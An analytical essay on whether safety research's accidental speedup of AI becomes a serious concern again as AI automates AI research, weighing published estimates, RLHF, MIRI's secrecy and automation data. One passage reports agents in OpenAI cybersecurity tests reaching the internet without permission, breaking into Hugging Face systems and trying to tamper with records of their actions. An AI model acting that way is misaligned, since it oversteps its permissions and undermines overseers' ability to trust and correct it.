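# Whether accidentally speeding up AI becomes a serious concern again once AI automates AI research

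## The worry about advancing AI by accident, and what has changed by late 2026

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it uses the same models, experiments and engineering as work to make AI more powerful, so safety researchers can speed up AI progress without meaning to. This side effect is called a capability externality. It worries people in the field because many think they have too little time to make AI safe, and faster progress leaves them with less.

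For some years, many AI safety researchers thought any accidental speedup from their work was negligible, since thousands of other researchers were pushing AI forward anyway. They made that judgment when people did nearly all of the research. By late 2026, AI systems do a large part of it, and the most advanced of those systems run inside a few companies.

### What the worry consists of

The usual example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Safety researchers want to know why a model behaves as it does, and engineers at an AI company may use the same knowledge to build a stronger one. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways this could happen. An interpretability tool might help engineers tune existing designs slightly better, or it might lead someone to a new way of building AI. The writer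 doubted that most interpretability work was much use for tuning, but granted another user's counterexample that software displaying the progress of a training run often directly shortens the cycle of trial and error. A commenter worried more that promising results lead people to found companies, and that competition among those companies then draws in further research.

How much any of this matters depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. Suppose a safety team publishes a trick that makes training 5 percent cheaper, and a company would have found the same trick four months later. The team's impact is four months of slightly cheaper training, plus whatever others built on the trick in that time. Estimating this for a real case is hard. The LessWrong contributor imagined many capability researchers moving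 into interpretability and making valuable discoveries there, and pointed out that even this might speed up AI less than it seems, because nobody knows what those researchers would have found otherwise.

The trick in that example is an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper without more computing power. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun has produced dozens of them. Volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standardized hardware, changing only the training method. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 documented improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Spread evenly, each improvement contributed a gain of a little over 4 percent. Two of the most active contributors told METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems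 can do, that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

The speedrun is also a small model of a diffuse phase, in which many groups push the frontier and ideas spread quickly among them. Each record is public and the next contestant starts from it, so if one volunteer had not taken part, another would probably have found the same improvement before long. In a concentrated phase, a few developers lead clearly and keep their best methods and models internal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of this secrecy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR study its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Any company has commercial reasons to keep its methods from rivals,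 so the redactions are weak evidence that the details were dangerous. Still, a leading developer treated an outside safety assessment as a possible capability externality.

### How the worry arose and faded

The best-known early attempt to act on the worry came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

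Several of Soares's reasons were practical. Writing papers took time, and half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders. But he also feared that he couldn't tell in advance whether his researchers' insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which keeps track of errors but doesn't make ordinary computation faster. If progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend) resembled interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An alignment theory of that sort might open new routes to more powerful AI, perhaps five or ten years later. Soares reported that researchers shied away from whole areas of thought for this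 reason, and that they thought more freely in private.

He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism. He also said the worry would be smaller if existing methods were already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's theories would then hardly have time to influence anyone's capabilities research. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, thought the step useful if only because others could see how it turned out.

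Less than three months later, OpenAI tried something related. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2, a text-writing model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but OpenAI released only a much smaller version. Its stated reason was misuse, such as fake news, impersonation and spam, rather than acceleration. As with acceleration, though, the case for withholding the model depended on what others would do anyway. OpenAI's staff acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped that holding it back would limit who did so first and leave time for debate. In May 2019 they released a version with 345 million parameters, partly because many others could already train something similar. By the time OpenAI published the full model that November, other developers had released larger ones, so the delay had not kept models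 of that size out of circulation.

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed everyone, including investors, what language models could do. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. A single safety paper seems to add very little to an effort of that size. This did much to quiet the worry about accidentally speeding up AI, but the worry never quite disappeared. One commenter on the LessWrong post wanted "don't publish" to be the default for interpretability discoveries. The post's writer was sympathetic but was not confident that such a rule would do more good than harm. MIRI eventually shifted its main work from research to policy and public communication.

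### How much of the research AI now does

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, collect the main published figures. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. It is easy to read too much into this increase, since a person may have made every important decision before the model wrote any code. The share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision is a more informative measure, and it rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

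Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, by which it means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Engadget, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the figure, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), with "leads" at AL4. More than 90 percent of the work is at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and none has reached AL5. Anthropic classified the work itself, using internal records such as Slack messages, and calls the index a prototype. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

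OpenAI instead measures how often agents succeed at tasks, and the rate varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

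METR's time horizons provide evidence from outside the AI companies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined the measure. A model has a four-hour horizon if it succeeds 50 percent of the time at tasks that typically take human experts four hours, regardless of how long the model itself runs. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that horizons rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but warns that the measurements have become very noisy.

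*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the main result is a horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months, with recent models able to finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling at that rate means about a tenfold increase in a year.

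There are good reasons not to read the chart as a forecast of automated research. Most of the human times for the new, longer tasks are estimates. The chart also covers tasks with checkable answers, and everyday work is messier. Faisal cites the writer Ramez Naam, who calculated from the internal data of two companies that the horizon on real work, at an 80 percent success rate, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher.

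People remain hardest to replace in work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for measuring AI and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier clearly below it. At OpenAI, people still set the direction, plan much of the experimental work, and catch serious mistakes in assignments that looked finished, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research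 agenda or designs its own successors.

So onset, the time from which AI systems rather than people drive most progress in AI, does not seem to have arrived, but the pace of progress has already changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) If both estimates are right, AI's help accounts for about 40 percent of the company's current progress, and most of that help consists of assisting people. The philosopher Toby Ord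 estimates a smaller speed-up of about 1.4 times from the public test scores, because one recent model came from a much larger training run and he allows for the one-off jump that usually brings. METR relied more on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

### A diffuse phase or a concentrated one

Old reassurances about accidental acceleration assumed that AI progress was spread across many groups, and in some respects it still looks that way in late 2026. Several companies are close together and pursuing the same goal. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* describes OpenAI's automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and its plan for a full AI researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk expects xAI to automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2027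 at the latest. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the best commercial ones. Even Anthropic's doubled pace looks smaller when its models are compared with its rivals'. METR thought this might mean that the company had been catching up rather than pulling ahead.

But all of these comparisons rely on public models. Rodriguez reports that METR's data included three internal Anthropic models better than any the public has used. Other companies also keep models back. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access, earlier in the year, to the most capable internal models at Google, Meta and OpenAI as well. These internal models are the ones that speed up research inside the companies, and nobody outside can say how far apart they are or how much their methods differ. It is also unclear how long such a lead in knowledge lasts.

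The two phases may also overlap. Four leading companies could each have found the same technique and kept it secret from the others. An outsider who published it would then tell the leaders nothing new but would help everyone behind them. If only one company had the technique, publishing it could help that company's closest rivals catch up. The effect of one person's work therefore depends on how many developers are near the front, but at least as much on what each of them already knows and what their AI systems could do with an idea that reached them a few months early.

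The open question is whether, under these conditions, one person's insight, evaluation, tool or disclosure would again make some level of AI capability arrive months earlier, or in different hands, than if that person had done nothing.

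## The view that individual contributions stay negligible

Some safety researchers think accidentally speeding up AI will not become a serious concern again. They expect a single insight, tool or test to bring powerful AI closer by hours, or at most by days, and they think people who fear a larger effect have rarely tried to estimate it. One reason they give is that few AI researchers work on safety, and those who do are not trying to make AI more powerful. They can also argue that automation makes each outsider matter even less, because a company with an enormous AI workforce needs few ideas from outside.

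### A small share of a large effort

In a forum debate about safety work that also makes AI more useful, one commenter expected that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. Even if 10 percent more people joined the field to work directly on capabilities, the commenter estimated, progress would be perhaps 3 percent faster.

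The figure is 3 percent rather than 10 because newcomers work on the same problems as everyone else and often find what a colleague would soon have found. They also need computing power for their experiments, and hiring people does not produce more chips.

A simple model in which the speed of progress grows with the number of researchers raised to some power reproduces both figures. With an exponent of about 0.31, 10 percent more researchers make progress 3 percent faster. If a safety researcher advances capabilities a tenth as much as someone who works on them full time, then ten safety researchers alongside ninety capabilities researchers count as one extra capabilities researcher, and progress goes about 0.3 percent faster. Even a 1 percent speedup over five years comes to only 18 days, or less than half an hour for each of a thousand safety researchers.

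The estimate covers the whole safety field at once, so it already includes the combined effect of individual researchers' work. This answers the objection in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher treated their own as negligible. If the estimate is wrong, the error is in its inputs.

A reply to the same post put those numbers into a formula that compares the harm of side effects with the benefit of the safety work:

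harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. B is how much a safety researcher who ignores side effects advances capabilities, compared with a capabilities researcher. C is how many months of safety progress would make up for one month of faster capabilities. The commenter suggested 1 or 10 percent for A, 10 percent for B and 10 for C.

At the higher value of A, the safety field produces a year of safety progress each year and also advances capabilities by 0.1 × 0.1 × 12 months, or a little under four days. That advance does as much harm as 1.2 months of safety progress does good, so side effects cancel a tenth of the benefit. If only 1 percent of researchers work on safety, side effects cancel a hundredth. The commenter's final estimate was also about 1 percent, partly because better hardware, experience with products and a more skilled workforce bring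 powerful AI closer too, not just research.

People disagree most about B. The commenter thought that many in the safety community would put it near 100 percent, and near 1,000 percent for good alignment work. If a tenth of researchers work in safety, a B of 100 percent would make the harm as large as the whole benefit. The commenter accepted that the worry would deserve attention at 100 percent and should weigh heavily in the choice of projects at 1,000 percent.

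C has probably changed since 2023, and 10 may well be too low now. The commenter expected C to rise as the wider world began to prepare for AI, because losing a month would then mean losing more preparation. But with A and B both at 10 percent, C would have to reach 100 before side effects cancelled out the benefit of safety work.

### The case of RLHF

The hardest case for this view is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a safety technique that ended up in ChatGPT, one of the most successful software products ever. In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of output they prefer. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defended the work he had done on the method at OpenAI. It appeared two months after the company launched ChatGPT.

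Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He thought RLHF would matter more later, but that by then companies would have strong reasons to develop it themselves. More generally, he expected safety research to contribute little to capabilities because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed up AI, and extra researchers bring diminishing returns.

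In a footnote he added later, he made what he called a wild guess about his own effect. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, though not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

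A few days is a lot for one person, about what the simple model above gives for the side effects of the whole safety field over four years. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the field was smaller then and because training language models was capabilities work that people did on purpose. Christiano thought the better argument against safety researchers at OpenAI was their part in that training, not RLHF. Still, his guess is a reason not to judge the most influential people by an average.

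A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought Christiano had left out the largest effect. The commenter said that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter compared the result to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and said the only other company to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

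Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was a convenient assistant that anyone could use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He said people would have noticed sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, arguing that the new money went more directly into building human-level AI and drew less careful companies into the race.

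Both estimates are for the whole launch, and RLHF was only one contribution to it. Even so, weeks are much longer than the half hour that the simple arithmetic gives for an average researcher. The difference comes from investment, which the arithmetic leaves out. A safety technique that adds nothing to researchers' knowledge can still speed up AI if it helps make a product that convinces investors.

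Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, later provided a rough comparison. The critic believed, based on another forum user's guesses, that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best methods instead of RLHF, and considered the result commercially unviable. Others thought Microsoft had used poor training data. The episode suggests that RLHF was more valuable than Christiano had thought, but the evidence is inconclusive because so much about Sydney's training was guesswork.

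Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Someone replied that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters a great deal. That seems right, but if RLHF helped safety by arriving early, its commercial effects arrived early too. So people who hold the view that individual contributions are negligible can't rely only on the claim that someone else would have done the work. They also have to show that the benefit was larger than the harm.

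*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* also argues that someone else might not have done it. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, and the market put little pressure on them, so an idea that seemed obvious to one person may not have occurred to others. This is a good objection to confident claims about 2017. It is weaker in late 2026, at least for techniques with an obvious commercial use, because several very rich companies are now looking for them.

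### What automation adds to the argument

In the simple model above, each outsider matters less if AI systems increase the effective research workforce. One more researcher speeds up progress by about 0.003 percent in a field of 10,000 and 0.0003 percent in a field of 100,000.

Ideas may become easy to generate. A company that can ask thousands of capable agents for ways to improve a training run won't wait for an outside researcher to publish one. But it can't test every suggestion, because serious tests need training runs and training runs need chips. An outside idea would therefore be one of many waiting to be tested. The many failed ideas behind the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that finding out what works takes more resources than thinking of things to try.

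Comparisons of existing models give this view some support. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of scale, techniques shared across the industry, and techniques that belong to one developer. It finds that computing power matters most at the frontier, where no company is likely to stay ahead for long without more of it than its rivals. Proprietary techniques matter more below the frontier, where they help developers build smaller models that perform well for their cost. If the leaders' own techniques do little to keep them ahead, a technique from a safety paper probably does little for them either, though it could do more for a company further back.

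In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. If they are right, a model that arrives a month early may bring forward changes in hospitals, schools and offices by much less than a month. This is reassuring about harms that depend on wide adoption, but much less so about a company losing control of an unreleased model, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to change how they work.

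The argument from automation also applies to a situation that hasn't fully arrived, since Kapoor and colleagues found that agents can't yet do open-ended research. As long as machine labour is plentiful and good judgment is scarce, an outsider who knows which experiment is worth running may still have judgment that a company with thousands of agents lacks.

### How unequal ideas are

This arithmetic uses averages, which are reliable only if ideas are roughly equal in value. The best evidence on whether they are comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to identify the inventions that had reduced the computing power needed to train language models. By an earlier estimate, a developer in 2023 could reach a given level of performance with one 22,000th of the computing power needed in 2012.

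The researchers trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, since the separate improvements multiply to 21.7, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. This eases the worry about publishing a minor trick, because a trick that looks useful by itself may add little to a system that already contains many others.

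They then trained models of different sizes to see which improvements grew with scale. One grew dramatically, the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7.

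Such gains multiply, so they should be compared by their logarithms. By that measure, two innovations account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could explain. The other gains they counted multiply to about 2.6. Even if small ideas made up the entire gap between 3,360 and 22,000, those two innovations would still account for about 72 percent of the total. Matching the Transformer would take about 150 improvements of the speedrun's average size.

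These figures are less reliable than they look. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model in 2023, so the results depend on extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested. The researchers left tokenizers (which split text into pieces for a model) and data selection out of their totals because the available estimates were too uncertain. They also studied only the first stage of training, which excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But even if the exact percentages are far off, some ideas would still matter much more than others.

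For most safety researchers, this strengthens the view, because their side effects probably resemble the small tweaks, if they help capabilities at all. But the work as a whole can still do harm even if the typical paper does none. Suppose that of a thousand safety papers, 999 have no effect on capabilities and one brings powerful AI forward by six months. The average effect is a little over four hours per paper, which seems negligible, yet holding back that one paper would save six months. It's unclear whether anyone could identify that paper, and Soares doubted that he could do so at MIRI.

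It also matters whether outsiders are likely to have the big ideas. A commenter in the RLHF debate pointed out that the Transformer came from ordinary language researchers at Google. Chinchilla scaling came from DeepMind. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the view that major advances come mostly from people looking for them.

One participant in the forum debate disagreed, arguing that people who worry about AI safety think harder than most about what very advanced AI would look like. This person saw RLHF as an early product of such thinking and thought interpretability might be next, by inspiring better designs. The commenter behind the 1 percent estimate replied that safety researchers' unusual ideas have mostly been irrelevant to progress, which has come more from spending money on larger models than from cleverness. In this commenter's view, safety-minded people had sped up AI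 mainly by training GPT-3, which they did deliberately.

Another researcher in the debate could not name a leading model that owed a gain in accuracy to interpretability. But accuracy is a narrow test, because unreliable answers keep businesses from using AI. Work that makes models more robust or honest can therefore attract customers and investment without improving any general ability. People who count only general abilities will choose a lower B than people who also count the money this work brings in. An outsider's approach that is unlike anything the companies are trying will probably fail, but if it works, the companies might have taken years to find it themselves.

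The findings about scale also affect the argument from automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. Once algorithms got ahead of the chips, new ideas from outsiders would be nearly worthless until more chips arrived, but so would those of the AI researchers. The paper also offers an explanation of the same history that is less favorable to this view. Perhaps researchers found methods that work best at large scale because computing power was growing quickly and those were the methods they needed. If so, researchers who are short of chips might start to find methods that work well at smaller scales.

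### What silence would cost

People who hold this view also argue that avoiding side effects would slow safety research far more than capabilities research. One commenter asked readers to suppose that safety researchers are as talented as capabilities researchers but less than a tenth as numerous. If all of them switched to capabilities work, they would speed it up by less than 10 percent. The commenter assumed that if they instead stopped publishing, safety research would slow by 50 percent, though nobody in the debate measured this. The commenter also agreed that the conclusion would change if safety work advanced capabilities more effectively than work aimed at capabilities.

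Avoiding risky topics would also set back safety work. The commenter who proposed the A × B × C formula guessed that ruling out 30 percent of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30 percent less safety work overall. Researchers would crowd into the remaining topics, where extra people help less. That loss would be far larger than the harm it avoids, which is perhaps 1 percent of the value of safety work.

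Christiano's main example was practical experience. He thought it was difficult to make progress on the harder alignment problems before anyone had tried the basic solutions and seen how they fail. A community that refused to work on anything useful to AI companies might give up engineering altogether, and would then struggle to implement its better ideas. Academics would find it especially hard not to publish, since they need publications to get jobs and grants, and many would probably move to other subjects.

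The researcher who saw little capability benefit in interpretability rejected this way of weighing safety against capabilities. This researcher wanted safety work to have as few side effects as possible, arguing that people under competitive pressure will always find a calculation that favours what they already want to do. Several kinds of work seemed to meet that standard, including detecting hidden triggers in models and most research on resisting adversarial inputs. The researcher who gave the 1 percent estimate replied that ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities are better than one unit of safety with no capabilities.

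The two disagreed less about publicity. Well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic had trained a similar assistant and used it for research with almost no public attention, even though its leaders believed that demonstrations would help them raise money. The commenter who gave the 1 percent estimate called this a reasonable example for others to follow. The commenter thought that a company that deliberately creates hype deserves criticism for speeding up AI, but that researchers who make its models safer and more useful mostly don't.

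## The view that the concern returns, and more strongly

Other safety researchers expect accidental acceleration to matter more once AI automates AI research than it did before. They give three reasons. First, with only a few organizations at the frontier, fewer people would soon find the same idea independently. Second, time just before automation begins is more valuable than earlier time, because safety methods, ways of verifying what AI developers do, and policy must all be ready by then. Third, a contribution that makes automation begin sooner also makes everything that follows happen sooner.

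### Two early calls for restraint

People were already asking for restraint when AI did very little research. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, written in the months after ChatGPT's launch, accepted that speeding up AI might sometimes be justified but called for overwhelming evidence first. Capabilities work brings money, prestige and publications, so people will find arguments for it more quickly than arguments against it. Any group can also go ahead without asking the others, and the group that does will tend to be the most optimistic about the consequences. A commenter who had worked on two safety teams hadn't felt those incentives, and thought safety researchers faced more social pressure to avoid capabilities work than to do it.

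Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, went further and wanted safety researchers to share ideas only in private, with colleagues they trust, because it is hard to tell in advance which ideas will make things better, and far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe. Leake applied this even to ideas that are already public, because an idea that has spread 85 percent of the way can still spread further, and to ideas with small effects, because the total risk depends on many small effects. Leake conceded that safety researchers had no good private channel and that secrecy would slow them down.

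Commenters replied that an idea does little for a company unless the company knows it is right. Researchers see far more proposals than they can try, so they ignore most of them unless they come with strong experimental results or a respected researcher's support.

Obscurity probably does less now than it did in 2024 to keep a small, easily tested trick in a safety paper from speeding up AI. People ignore most papers because reading and testing them takes time, but a company with tens of thousands of AI agents could have them read every safety paper and run the experiments that need little compute. Testing ideas that need a large training run would still be limited by the supply of chips. However, agents are also most likely to find the small, easily tested tricks on their own.

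Davidmanheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* extends the call for restraint to the AI systems that are taking over the work. This follows naturally from the two earlier posts, because if a few hundred safety researchers speeding up AI by accident is a problem, thousands of agents doing it deliberately is a much bigger one.

### Fewer people to find the same idea

If two hundred groups work on similar problems and one withholds an idea, another will soon find it. If only three or four groups could find it, this may take longer, though how much longer depends on how often each group has such ideas.

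*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as an example of a long delay. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Companies then trained their models to reason this way, which made them much more capable. A critic asked how anyone could know that the delay had slowed progress drastically, and the post offers no measurement. Still, the case suggests that an easy and valuable technique can go unnoticed for years when few people are looking.

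ChinaTalk's more recent *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, read blog posts, and pick up ideas from parties in San Francisco. Together, these shortcuts save them about seven months. Much of that saving comes from access to the models, so a single published idea must account for very little of it. Still, the saving is evidence against the assumption that any well-funded company would quickly find everything by itself.

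The weakness of this argument is that one company with 30,000 agents may explore more directions than two hundred university groups. Copies of the same model may tend to overlook the same things, but a rival's model might catch them. The argument is therefore strongest for ideas that agents are bad at finding, such as those that require an unusual starting point or good judgment about what is worth trying. It also applies more to employees of the leading companies, who may know something that nobody outside does, than to academics whose work builds on published papers.

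### What a month is worth at different times

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks extra time is much more valuable now than in 2023, when thousands of people signed a call to pause AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so he compared studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight, and believes that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

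It matters which period a contribution shortens, and that may have little to do with when someone made it. Suppose an insight three years before onset saves the whole field a month. Every later model then arrives a month sooner, but the time between models stays the same, so researchers still have as long with each generation as they would have had. The lost month is an early one, and a contribution removes a late month only if it shortens a late stage, for example by making research agents better at training their successors.

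Losing a month three years before onset does little harm to safety research that depends on studying particular models, because the models available then are too different from the ones that will matter. It does more harm to work that takes a fixed amount of time however many people join in, such as passing laws, negotiating agreements between countries, building equipment to verify those agreements, and some theory. In a toy model from an older forum debate, making AI safe requires 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can divide up 900 of them, but the rest consists of four problems that can be worked on in parallel but each take 25 years. If powerful AI is 26 years away, speeding it up by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time to solve those four problems, even if it helps researchers finish all the work that they can share.

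For those four problems, an early year is worth as much as a late one, which is a good objection to the claim that time near onset is always more valuable. But the example also shows that lost time matters most to projects that would only just have finished. If three years are left and a month is lost, a 25-year project would have failed anyway, and a six-month project can usually still finish in time. But a law that takes three years to draft, pass and put into force would come too late.

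Losing a month just before AI starts to automate AI research most hurts the safety research that depends on studying current models. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Nobody could have studied behavior like this in the models of 2023. The lost month also hurts work on verification, because people can now test methods on the companies they will have to check. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee.

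One extra month at this stage helps policy less, unless a measure is almost ready. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were no new laws or real enforcement.

One participant in the earlier debates thought safety work done close to a catastrophe was at least ten times as valuable as most other safety work. That would raise the ratio of harm to benefit in the A × B × C formula. If the lost month is worth ten ordinary ones, C, the months of safety progress needed to make up for it, rises from 10 to 100. With A and B both at 10 percent, side effects then cancel the entire benefit of safety work. This applies only to current work that shortens the final stretch. Safety work done during that stretch is also worth more, which brings the ratio back down.

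During onset, far more can happen in a month. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck emerged. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. No legislature could pass a new law fast enough to respond, so governments could only use powers they already had. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare in advance, and they warn that "the window for action may close". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues for preparing early for problems that few governments have begun to consider, such as the rights of digital beings.

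Losing a month during the onset of automated AI research would affect policy and verification mainly by leaving fewer chances to use existing tools. For example, inspectors might not have time to test a model before it helps build the next one. The effect on safety research is less clear, since AI could speed that up as well. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defense to keep pace in cybersecurity, where both are mostly software. In biology, AI could help design vaccines as fast as it helps design viruses, but people would still have to manufacture and administer the vaccines, while viruses spread by themselves.

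Human researchers may also accomplish less in a month during onset than in a month just before it, because they lose practice at finding faults as AI takes over the work. If so, the time just before onset is the most valuable for research that people do themselves. All of this assumes a sharp acceleration. Chan and colleagues also consider a milder one, in which AI becomes superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general. The difference between the three months would then be smaller.

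### Bringing onset forward

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* has a graph in which a small early gain makes AI reach a lethal level much sooner. A critic in the comments noticed that the "small" gain on the graph amounted to a third to a half of the time remaining. The critic also pointed out that if capabilities grow exponentially, an advance that saves the field a month brings every later date forward by a month, whether it comes early or late.

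One defender of the post replied that early investment compounds. If a discovery attracts $2 billion and that sum grows by 20 percent a year, it becomes about $12 billion after ten years. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because on an exponential curve the gap in capabilities keeps widening while the gap in dates stays the same, and the dates determine how long people have to prepare. When AI improves AI, however, an advance might bring later dates forward by more time than it first saved.

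The argument requires only that speeding up AI by a month brings onset forward by a month, and that something important doesn't move forward with it. Chan and colleagues say that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. If onset comes a month early, there is a month less to establish them. The benefits of AI, including new medical treatments, also arrive a month early, which could matter a great deal to people who are seriously ill. Those who hold this view still think the trade is a bad one, because the world could recover from a delay in the benefits but perhaps not from losing control of AI.

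It is harder to show that a particular contribution would change the date of onset at all. Onset requires many things at once, including enough chips, reliable agents and some substitute for human judgment. If a company won't have enough chips until June, a method found in March for improving its agents' memory may not make onset come any sooner.

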